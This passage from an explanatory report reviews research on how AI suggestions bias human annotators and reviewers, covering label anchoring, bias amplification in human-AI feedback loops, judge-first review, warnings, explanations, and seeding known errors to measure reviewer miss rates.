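An early experiment on pre-filled labels found signs of both. Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, had two annotators label the part of speech of each word in 50 English sentences. They first did this by hand and later corrected labels from a program, which was 96.4% accurate for half of the sentences and 81.6% for the rest. The table shows how often their final labels matched an existing reference.

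| | By hand | Correcting the program |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, accurate program | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Annotator 2, accurate program | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Annotator 1, weak program | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Annotator 2, weak program | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The annotators' agreement was 0.947 by hand and 0.983 with the accurate program, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This partly reflected a real improvement, because the weaker annotator's accuracy rose by three points. The stronger annotator did not improve, but their errors were mostly random by hand and more systematic with the program. About four of their nine errors with the program came from labelling a past participle as an adjective, a mistake the program tended to make.

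Fort and Sagot attributed the stronger annotator's drop with the weak program to a lapse in concentration, because the errors were so obvious. Two annotators and 25 sentences per program are too few to say how large these effects usually are, and the annotators had already seen the sentences once. Pre-filled labels did save time, since ten sentences took the annotators about 7.5 and 11.5 minutes by hand and about 2.5 minutes each with the accurate program. Beck and colleagues warn that later studies often judged such labels by agreement between annotators, which can overstate the labels' quality when every annotator has seen the same suggestions.

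### Language-model suggestions in subjective annotation

Careful people may disagree about the themes in what someone has said, whereas parts of speech usually have a right answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied theme labelling in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, using 200 quotes from community discussions in New York about vaccines and the pandemic, with 20 possible labels such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five online workers annotated each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the screen. The preregistered experiment had 410 annotators, including those in a partial repeat on quotes from Boston and another using suggestions from the open model Llama.

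A majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when they saw no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they did, depending on how the labels appeared. The share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Highlighted labels had the strongest effect. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those who saw none, so inattention alone is unlikely to explain the change.

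The suggestions also made the models look better. The researchers scored the models' labels with the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's labels were identical in both comparisons, so the whole improvement came from changing the human labels they were scored against. An organisation that tests a model against labels people made with that model's help is partly measuring how much the model influenced those people.

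The conclusions drawn from the quotes could change too. Unassisted annotators identified basing the decision on data as a reason for getting vaccinated in four of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of three personal reasons. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions identified it in 19, which tied it for second.

It is unclear whether the assisted labels were worse. The unassisted annotators often disagreed with one another, and GPT-4's suggestions may have drawn the assisted annotators' attention to themes they would otherwise have overlooked. One test would be to score GPT-4 against the labels of people who had seen only Llama's suggestions. GPT-4's score should rise almost as much as it did with its own suggestions if any reasonable suggestion helps people see what is in a quote, but much less if people mainly adopt what they are shown. Whether the labels were worse also depends on what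 they are for. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) distinguishes between approximating an expert, a particular group of annotators and a range of perspectives. If the goal is a range of perspectives, losing disagreement in itself makes the labels worse.

Some dataset builders have adopted judge-first review because of such results, including the team behind *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset.

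### From labels to a trained model

A model trained on people's labels learns to predict what they would say, including their consistent mistakes. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reports a field experiment on this with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. In one condition, participants gave yes-or-no verdicts on images of blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. Individuals missed between 35% and 40% of the cancerous cells, and pooling nine verdicts per image reduced this to 28%. Image-recognition networks trained on the pooled labels missed 24% of the cancerous cells in new images, so they reproduced most of the bias.

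In another experiment, a network greatly amplified a human bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A network trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

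The amplification came from noise in the labels. People's answers were right only 63% of the time, so the network often had little basis for its output except that "more sad" was the slightly more common label. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training networks on artificial labels with the same three-point bias. The bias stayed at three points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but when they were random, the network's output was always "more sad". That output is the best choice when the faces don't help predict the label, because it is right 53% of the time. The blood-cell networks may not have amplified the bias because pooling nine people's verdicts removes much of the noise, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

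Developers use preference labels to train a reward model, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If labellers overrate a confident tone, the reward model can learn to do the same, and training then rewards the language model for sounding confident. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that changes in labellers' state as they work may also distort their choices, and that this distortion may persist through both stages of training. The paper presents this as a risk to audit for, not as a measured effect.

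### From the model to the next reviewer

Glickman and Sharot then showed the biased network's answers to 50 new people. For each group of faces, participants gave their own answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. When the two answers differed, participants switched 33% of the time.

Participants working alone chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. When they worked with the network, they chose it in 56.3% of the answers they gave before seeing the network's, an increase of 0.84 standard deviations. This figure rose to 61.4% in the last block of trials. Participants had learned the network's bias and were applying it to new faces. Recording their own answer first kept it from being influenced by the network's answer on that trial, but the network still influenced their first answers on later trials.

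A parallel chain of people did not have this effect. People who learned from the first group's answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time, about as often as the first group. The people who then saw their answers showed no significant increase in bias. The difference arose partly because the network's answers were more biased, so people had more bias to learn. The label also affected how much they learned. When the researchers attributed the network's answers to a person, people chose "more sad" 55.3% of the time in the last block, instead of 61.4%.

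In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading to the right. Practice with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 points to 13.5, or 0.32 standard deviations. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about two points, or 0.28 standard deviations. Participants thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, although the researchers measured equally strong effects.

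The third experiment used a real image generator, Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of a financial manager. After seeing these pictures, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. The increase was 0.46 standard deviations larger than in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns.

Participants in these experiments had some reason to trust the AI. In the faces experiment, the researchers told them that it had been trained for the task but did not tell them which answers were correct. Reviewers who regularly learn the true outcome might notice the bias and discount it. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the learned bias lasts.

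### How much of the loop researchers have observed

Experiments support each link in the cycle separately. Schroeder and colleagues showed that AI suggestions change people's labels. Trained models inherit errors from labels, and biased models change people's later judgements. Glickman and Sharot observed these last two effects in sequence, starting from labels people had made without AI. They did not train a second network on the answers of people influenced by the first, so nobody knows whether the bias would have grown, levelled off or shrunk in another round. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes the whole cycle as a "vicious loop", but it argues that bias returns to the training data without measuring this.

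In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for AI influence outside the laboratory, in forecasts on the website Metaculus. Three AI models made strongly correlated errors on 568 questions (r = 0.77). If many forecasters consulted the models, the crowd should have drifted towards the same errors. Spiro compared the crowd's forecasts on 179 questions shortly before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After accounting for movement towards the true outcome, the crowd had moved about 2% of the way to the models' forecasts (95% confidence interval −3% to 7%).

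This is weak evidence that AI has no influence. The later forecasts date from around February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long, and the three models Spiro tested did not yet exist. The crowd was also much more accurate than any of the models, so its members had good reason to ignore them.

A direct test of the missing step, from assisted labels to a new model's errors, would have two groups label the same items, one with a model's suggestions and one without. Researchers would then train a new model on each set of labels and compare both models' answers with those of experts who had never seen the original model's output. If the model trained on assisted labels repeated more of the original model's mistakes, that would suggest the mistakes had passed through the labels. Repeating the procedure with that model's suggestions would show whether the errors grow.

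## Changing what the reviewer sees and when

Reviewers can repeat an AI's mistakes because they usually see its answer before forming their own. An organisation can show the answer later or change what appears beside it. The table lists the main proposals.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Status in AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-first review | Anchoring on the AI's answer | Tested |
| Warnings and nudges | Accepting answers without checking | Tested |
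| Reliability on similar past cases | Guessing the error rate from memory | Tested |
| Natural frequencies | Neglecting the base rate | Proposed |
| Explanations | Having no way to see how the AI reached its answer | Tested |
| The strongest case for each option | Anchoring on the option the AI favours | Proposed |
| Consider-the-opposite prompts | Noticing only evidence that fits the answer | Proposed |

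Any of these changes could reduce missed errors just by making reviewers more suspicious, so it matters whether needless corrections also rise.

### Judge-first review

In judge-first review, reviewers must look at the evidence before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argued for this kind of step in *To trust or to think* (2021), calling it cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they take advice. They reported that it can reduce overreliance, but later trials have been less encouraging.

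*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested judge-first review with an AI whose accuracy fell during the experiment. Thirty doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in validation as 96%, but in the experiment it was 90% for the first ten cases, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the ten after that and zero for the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they answered. The others classified each sound without the advice, then saw it and could change their answer.

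Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the judge-first group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the advice first. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when asked directly about changes in the system. The judge-first group's first answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, so these participants were hearing the sounds about as well as before but were giving up right answers for wrong advice.

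This is good evidence that judge-first review did not help, and weaker evidence that it did harm. The groups did equally well over the whole experiment, although the pattern across blocks differed significantly between them. The 95% confidence interval for the 12.5-point gap in the last block, calculated from the spread of scores, runs from about −2 to 27 points. That rules out more than a small benefit from answering first in that block, but it is compatible with no difference. The last block was also unusual because the researchers paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, and they can't tell how much of the result came from this mismatch.

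The participants also had a reason to defer. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time, with independent errors. The two should then disagree on 27% of cases, and the AI should be right in 89% of those. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants' confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, as one would expect if they blamed themselves for the growing number of disagreements.

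Judge-first review does leave a record that could expose such a failure. When the AI is always wrong, the same doctor would disagree with it on 75% of cases instead of 27%. Few participants noticed the change, but a program that counted disagreements could have detected it within a block or two.

Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes a trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft in which 70 doctors worked through written cases, giving their opinion either before or after the AI. Their reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor did, a difference that was not significant. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen the doctor's list, and 3% of the time when it had gone first. A reviewer who shows the AI their answer may therefore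 get agreement that is worth little as a second opinion. When reviewers judge first, their answer should also be hidden from the AI.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 86 people decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. In one condition, its answer appeared with the faces. In another, people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The rates below are calculated from the published breakdown of decisions.

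| | AI's answer shown at once | Own answer first, AI's only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI's errors missed | 28% | 38% |
| AI's right answers rejected | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| All decisions wrong | 7.7% | 6.8% |

With judge-first review, people in Kokje and colleagues' study missed more of the AI's errors and made fewer needless corrections. One would expect fewer missed errors and possibly more needless corrections, but on about a quarter of the AI's errors, people made the same mistake before seeing its answer, so they saw no disagreement and had no reason to look again. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance but also lead people to reject more correct advice. That holds for the cases in which people saw the advice, but counting every case gives the opposite result. The overall difference in accuracy was not significant, and each condition included only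 three AI errors per person.

In another of their experiments, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer when they wanted it, and did so for 27% of the pairs. Giving them this choice did not change overall accuracy either. People who asked for the answer tended to follow it, whether it was right or wrong.

A stricter version gives the reviewer no chance to revise their answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that accuracy improves when the person and the AI judge each case independently and a rule combines their answers. Neither answer can anchor the other, but the rule would still let through mistakes that both make, and the reviewer no longer makes the final decision. That may be fine for labelling, but the AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override the output.

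### When the first answer becomes an anchor

Judge-first review can also lead reviewers to reject correct advice, because they already have an answer of their own to defend. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (*Under what influence*, 2026) measured how often this happened in four medical studies in which clinicians answered before seeing an AI's advice.

Their measure of self-anchoring covers cases in which the clinician's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. It divides the odds that the clinician kept the wrong answer by the odds that the clinician switched to the right one. When both outcomes are a small share of all decisions, this ratio is close to the number of wrong answers kept for each one corrected. A parallel measure covers cases in which the first answer was right and the AI was wrong. The percentages below are approximate conversions of these ratios.

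| Task | Clinicians | Self-anchoring ratio | Wrong answers corrected after right advice | Right answers abandoned after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 | 6.94 | 13% | 2% |
| Endoscopy | 274 | 1.90 | 34% | 17% |
| ECG | 21 | 0.96 | 51% | 23% |
| Spinal X-ray | 7 | 0.20 | 83% | 16% |

The radiologists reading knee scans hardly changed their judgments. Wrong advice almost never misled them, but they also ignored most of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. The orthopaedists reading X-rays were much better at telling good advice from bad, although seven people judging 12 images each is too small a sample for firm conclusions.

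Some of these differences may reflect sensible judgement. The radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own and their AI 80%, so neither was clearly more likely to be right when they disagreed. The clinicians reading ECGs were right 56% of the time and their AI 70%. If their errors were independent, the AI was right in about 65% of the cases where exactly one of them was, so the clinicians had more reason than the radiologists to switch to the AI's answer.

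All four studies used judge-first review, so they can't show that recording an answer made clinicians cling to it; they might have been just as stubborn if they had seen the advice first. The heart-sound participants also recorded an answer, but readily abandoned correct ones. They had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, and they were losing confidence in themselves. A first answer is probably a stronger anchor for experienced people who trust their own reading, like the radiology residents who rarely changed a classification after seeing an AI's rating.

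### Warnings and nudges

Warnings are easy to add, and the AI Act's wording about remaining aware of automation bias seems to encourage them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested them in three experiments. Participants classified 60 images of fictitious tissue, with an AI's help, by whether most cells were dark or light. The AI was wrong about ten images, all with the same 60:40 mix of colours. Participants then classified more images without the AI. The table shows their error rates for images with the mix that the AI got wrong.

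| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | None | 29% | 19% |
| | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 online participants) | None | 30% | 28% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 online participants) | None | 35% | 24% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
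| | Same warning, but no AI help | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that warnings help and that organisations should state the error rate as well as the accuracy. The evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest. In the first experiment, the group told the AI was "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. The "20% wrong" group did not differ significantly from the group told "80% correct". The third experiment repeated the second with the same warning, but this time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on.

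The third experiment also tested whether a warning stops people from repeating the AI's mistakes after it is removed. People who had used the AI without a warning still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while warned people did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so a protective effect is plausible but unproven.

The warnings did no visible harm. In the first experiment, all three groups made equally few mistakes where the AI was right. But the task was so easy that people could reject good advice and still answer correctly. On a task that reviewers can't do well alone, a warning that makes them reject right answers would lead to needless corrections, and these experiments can't show how many.

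A nudge changes how a choice appears without removing any option. Qazi and colleagues, whose earlier trial gave doctors flawed ChatGPT advice, tested a behavioural nudge meant to reduce automation bias in a 2026 trial with 72 doctors. Such a nudge has an advantage over a warning at the start of a session because it can appear with the case, while the doctor is deciding. Researchers need to test both nudges and warnings on correct advice as well as wrong advice, because a doctor who distrusts all advice will also catch the planted errors.

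Asking people whether they should trust the AI has not improved their decisions so far. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested this with 20 doctors in Japan. Those who were asked diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for those who were not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The doctors who were asked judged correctly whether to trust the AI only 61.5% of the time. Their diagnoses were far more accurate when they judged this correctly, but those cases may have been easier.

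### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

Reviewers who are shown an AI's accuracy don't have to guess its error rate from memory. But an AI that is right 80% of the time overall may be right 95% of the time on some types of cases and 50% on others, so reviewers need the figure for cases like the one they are reviewing.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of information in an experiment with 272 people. Participants used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. An AI was right about 80% of them. The researchers trained a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups using yes-or-no questions, to predict where the AI went wrong. They then reported the AI's accuracy for each group of similar people.

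| Information shown | Judgements correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. They were also the only ones to beat the 80% that anyone could have scored by accepting every prediction.

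*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) apparently discusses the same experiment and applies it to medicine. It reports that stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions at all, while information about similar cases did, and it recommends the latter for clinical systems. But chance could easily explain the difference in the 2025 figures, where the two groups were 1.9 points apart with a standard error of about 1.7 points. The AI's own confidence score did at least as well, and most systems can produce one without a second model.

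Gurney and colleagues also call information about similar cases especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. Behzad and colleagues' results fit poorly with this claim. They chose the AI's eight errors so that the extra information gave a warning for four and false reassurance for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the AI's confidence or its record on similar cases rejected more of the errors that came with a warning, but accepted more of those that came with false reassurance. People shown the record accepted slightly fewer of the falsely reassuring errors than people shown the confidence score, but the difference was not significant.

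The value of such information therefore depends on how often it leads reviewers to the right judgement. An organisation could check this on past cases before showing reviewers the information. If most of the AI's errors fall in groups with a good record, reviewers who see the figures will miss more errors.

Information about an AI's accuracy may also fail to change how much people follow its recommendations. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people used AI recommendations to judge whether someone was over 21. When the AI said a person was over 21, it was right 73% of the time. People who received accuracy information estimated this at 71% on average, and people without it at 65%. But both groups moved towards the AI's recommendations by about the same amount.

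Participants in the income experiment learned the right answer after every decision, which reviewers seldom do. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that this feedback matters a great deal. In one of its experiments, participants received the right answers and adjusted to how helpful their assistant was. In another, participants did not receive them, and the assistant's helpfulness had no effect on how far they followed it in the final trials. The heart-sound participants also worked without feedback. An accuracy figure may be most useful to reviewers who never find out which answers were right, but the income experiment did not test it without feedback.

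### Natural frequencies

Natural frequencies present reliability as counts of cases from a single group. The instructions in the heart-sound trial said the AI had recognised 97% of abnormal recordings and 89% of normal ones. Suppose a clinic uses the AI on 2,000 patients, 100 of whom have an abnormal heart sound. The AI would flag 97 of those 100 and 209 of the other 1,900. Of the 306 flagged patients, 97, or 32%, would have an abnormal heart sound.

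Half of the recordings in the experiment were abnormal. At that rate, the same AI would flag 970 of 1,000 abnormal recordings and 110 of 1,000 normal ones, so 90% of its flags would be right. The percentages in the instructions are the same in both settings, so a reader has to combine them with the base rate to work out how likely a flag is to be right, whereas the count "97 of 306" already includes the base rate.

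Counts can also show how much evidence supports a figure. An accuracy of 82.5% on similar cases might come from 33 cases out of 40 or from 3,300 out of 4,000. With 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 91%.

The income experiment gave accuracy in percentages, and the experiments that reworded Linda and similar problems as frequencies involved no AI, so the benefit of counts for reviewers is expected but untested. Counts should help reviewers who would otherwise neglect the base rate, but they would not help someone misled by a polished answer or an outdated accuracy figure.

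### Explanations

If an AI shows how it reached its answer, the reviewer may be able to see where it went wrong. The best-known test of this is a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. According to Bihorac, predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy was 61.7% with biased predictions alone and 63.9% when the system also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray it had used, a small improvement that was not significant. Highlighting the parts of an image a model used may not reveal that the model misinterpreted them.

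Language models can explain their answers in words, but these explanations may not make reviewers more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people working alone solved visual puzzles only 24.6% of the time. With various kinds of AI support, accuracy rose to between 53.5% and 60.5%, but explanations added no detectable benefit beyond that of the prediction itself.

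The type of support may still have changed which mistakes people made. With explanations from a language model, people agreed with 84.2% of the right predictions and recovered from 16.2% of the wrong ones. When they saw the AI's probability for its answer instead, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. These differences are only descriptive. If they are real, explanations helped people accept right predictions but made it harder to recover from wrong ones. At these rates, the two kinds of support would give equal accuracy if the AI were right about 72% of the time. Explanations would do better above that level, and probabilities would do better below it.

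*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Its participants used an AI that was right 75% of the time and drew on more than one type of input. Some saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of input, an explanation, or both. The share of decisions in which people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice rose from 61.8% with only the overall advice to 66.9% with both the separate advice and the explanation. People accepted more correct advice but did not get detectably better at rejecting wrong advice. Even the best group would have scored higher, at 75%, by accepting all of the AI's advice.

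An explanation may therefore mainly persuade reviewers, by making a wrong answer look more like a right one. Explanations seem more promising when they are easier to check than the answer, for example when they point to the clause or table cell that supports it.

The effect of explanations may also vary between people. Cau and Spano (2025) studied need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, explanations of individual predictions reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among people with a high one. Explanations could therefore help some of an organisation's reviewers and mislead others, even if the organisation finds no effect on average.

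### Arguments for each option and reasons against the answer

An AI that argues for only one of two reasonable options can sway the reviewer's choice, as the coding agent did with the analysts' choice of method. The researchers in that trial suggest that the agent present the strongest case for each option. The reviewer could then compare the options instead of starting from a single answer.

Having the AI argue both sides suits decisions on which informed people can differ, such as whether to measure farm productivity per hectare or per unit of cost. It is riskier when one answer is wrong. If an AI is right 95% of the time, its choice of answer is useful information, and the reviewer loses it when the AI argues equally well for both sides. A good language model can also make a persuasive case for a wrong figure. A trial would have to include questions with known answers to measure how often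 reviewers chose the wrong side because of its argument.

A related approach has the AI direct attention without recommending anything. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment in which an AI told players of a game either what to do or when to pay attention. Both kinds of signal helped compared with having no AI. The attention signals encouraged players to think harder, while the recommendations tended to replace their judgement.

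Bihorac also describes a study in China in which one AI tutor asked medical students to explain their reasoning and another gave answers on request. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, 24.6% of the students who had started with questions alone solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from the start and 9% of those who worked without AI. The result comes from one case and from 389 of the 496 students who began the study. The study measured what students learned, not how well they reviewed an AI's output, but an AI that asks a reviewer about an overlooked clause might help in the same way.

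A consider-the-opposite prompt asks the reviewer for reasons the AI's answer might be wrong. It follows most directly from the selective accessibility account of anchoring, but it could work even if that account is wrong, because a reviewer who has to name a possible error must look for one.

Reviewers would also have to argue against the right answers, which could lead them to reject some. Suppose an AI is wrong in 500 of 10,000 outputs, and the prompt reduces the share of errors that reviewers miss from 30% to 20%. Reviewers would then catch 50 more errors. If the prompt also made them reject 50 more of the 9,500 right outputs, or just over 0.5%, it would have no net benefit, assuming that each kind of mistake does equal harm.

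The prompt would be easier to justify if it were used selectively. If a confidence score could be used to select 1,000 outputs containing half of the errors, the same ten-point improvement would catch 25 more errors. Needless corrections among the 750 correct outputs in that group would have to rise by more than three percentage points to cancel the gain. Reviewers would also answer a tenth as many prompts, so they should be less likely to type the same stock objection every time.

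## Measuring reviewers and organising the review

Most organisations can't tell how many errors their reviewers miss, because an error that nobody noticed leaves no record. An approval rate of 97% could mean that the AI is very accurate or that reviewers have stopped reading. One way to find out is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the outputs and count how many the reviewers catch.

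### How to seed errors

The result depends heavily on which mistakes the organisation plants. The workers who checked emissions figures missed 18% of altered digits but 69% of the errors that broke a rule. A test using only altered digits would have put their miss rate at 18%, but if half of the AI's real errors were altered digits and half broke a rule, the true rate would be about 44%. The safest mistakes to plant are the AI's own past ones, in the proportions in which they occur. But reviewers caught most of the mistakes on record, so these are probably easier to catch than average. Adding errors that came to light later, for example through a client's complaint, makes the test more realistic.

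Outputs with planted errors should appear at random points in the ordinary queue and look like any other output. Reviewers can know that the organisation plants errors, as long as they can't tell where.

A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted mistake, so the organisation also needs to include outputs it knows are correct and count how many the reviewer rejects or changes. The scorer should check that the reviewer objected to the planted mistake and not to something else.

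After the reviewer gives a verdict, the software can show them the mistake. It must then remove the seed and return the AI's original output to the queue, since nobody has reviewed it yet. If 3% of the items in a labelling project were seeds and reviewers missed 30% of them, leaving them in would make an extra 0.9% of the labels wrong. If the seed is an email or a command, the software has to block it even when the reviewer approves it.

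Seeds also help estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If reviewers caught 70% of the seeds and 350 real errors, there were probably about 500 real errors, of which about 150 remain. This assumes the seeds were as hard to catch as the real errors.

A reviewer who misses 30 of 100 seeds has an estimated miss rate of 30%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 · √(0.3 · 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.09

or 9 percentage points either way. The table shows how the margin shrinks with more seeds, and how many outputs one person would have to review to encounter that many.

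| Seeds | 95% margin at 30% missed | Outputs reviewed if 3% are seeds | Outputs reviewed if 0.1% are seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 points | 833 | 25,000 |
| 100 | 9 points | 3,333 | 100,000 |
| 400 | 4.5 points | 13,333 | 400,000 |

A small organisation may never be able to measure each reviewer precisely, but it can still measure the team. Twenty reviewers with 25 seeds each give 500 results, so the margin of error for their average is about 4 points.

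### Evidence from airport screening

Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. The screener learns at once whether the threat was artificial. If it was, they have to examine the bag again without the inserted image.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags had one. To find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones, they measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. In the earlier periods, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which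 they consider enough for a first indication. For decisions that affect someone's job, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images.

The test became less informative as scores improved. By the last half-year, it took 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7, because most screeners caught nearly everything and their scores were hard to tell apart. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. The same advice would apply to an AI review team that catches almost all of its seeds.

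The scores also predicted performance on real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of the items. A score one standard deviation higher on the artificial images went with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a larger share of the artificial threats than of the real objects, so the scores overstated how well they detected real ones. One reason may be that some of the images look fake. Screeners in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) thought about a third of the images did.

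Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who reports something suspicious and learns that it was not a test image may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Someone reviewing AI outputs might make the same mistake, so the feedback message should say only that the item was not a seed and still needs checking.

### Whether seeds improve detection

Seeding makes errors more common, which should weaken the prevalence effect (people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare). Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* with students searching for letters hidden among similar ones. Mixing known targets into the task helped the students find more of the real ones, with almost no increase in false alarms.

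The benefit was largely limited to the target seeded most often. In an experiment with 160 students and two possible targets, seeding only one target did not improve detection of the other. In another, with 81 students, the detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the target that made up 80% of the seeds. For the other target, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not significant. Eye tracking suggested that seeds led people to look at shapes resembling the seeded target. If reviewers of AI outputs respond similarly, a steady supply of altered digits will help them spot altered digits but not broken rules.

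Students who received feedback on the seeds found 75% of targets, compared with 68% for those who did not. The gap was not significantly larger in the block with seeds than in the block without them, so some of it may have come from differences between the groups. Showing reviewers the seeds they missed is still sensible, because an unnoticed seed can't change how common they think errors are.

### Reliance drills and trials with AI

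*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes seeding errors for people who use AI advice at work. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly impairs the AI's output and checks whether the user follows it. The closest precedent is the fake scam emails that companies send to test their own staff.

The proposal's five steps are choosing the mistake, assessing the risk, running the drill, checking for harm and correcting over-reliance. The risk assessment may rule out a live drill, and Hunter and colleagues would never run one in nuclear command. They suggest giving people who fail a simple warning first, then training if that doesn't work. A debriefing should keep people from becoming too suspicious of good advice.

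By their definition, a person over-relies on an AI when they follow its advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. Missing a seeded error isn't enough to show this. An emissions worker who doesn't understand the rules will miss a rule-based error with or without the AI, so failing the drill would show a lack of knowledge rather than over-reliance. To tell the two apart, the organisation needs to know how people do on similar items without the AI.

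One example is a doctor who checks AI-drafted emails to patients, with a mistake deliberately planted in one email per thousand. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day would need 2,000 working days to encounter 100 planted mistakes. At that rate, planted mistakes might keep people alert, but they can't measure one doctor's miss rate.

Hunter and colleagues also outlined a trial with about 150 medical students, who would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills. Nobody appears to have published such a trial since. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends planting errors in the output of AI agents, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the scores to judge performance. Reviewers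 might then concentrate on spotting the planted errors.

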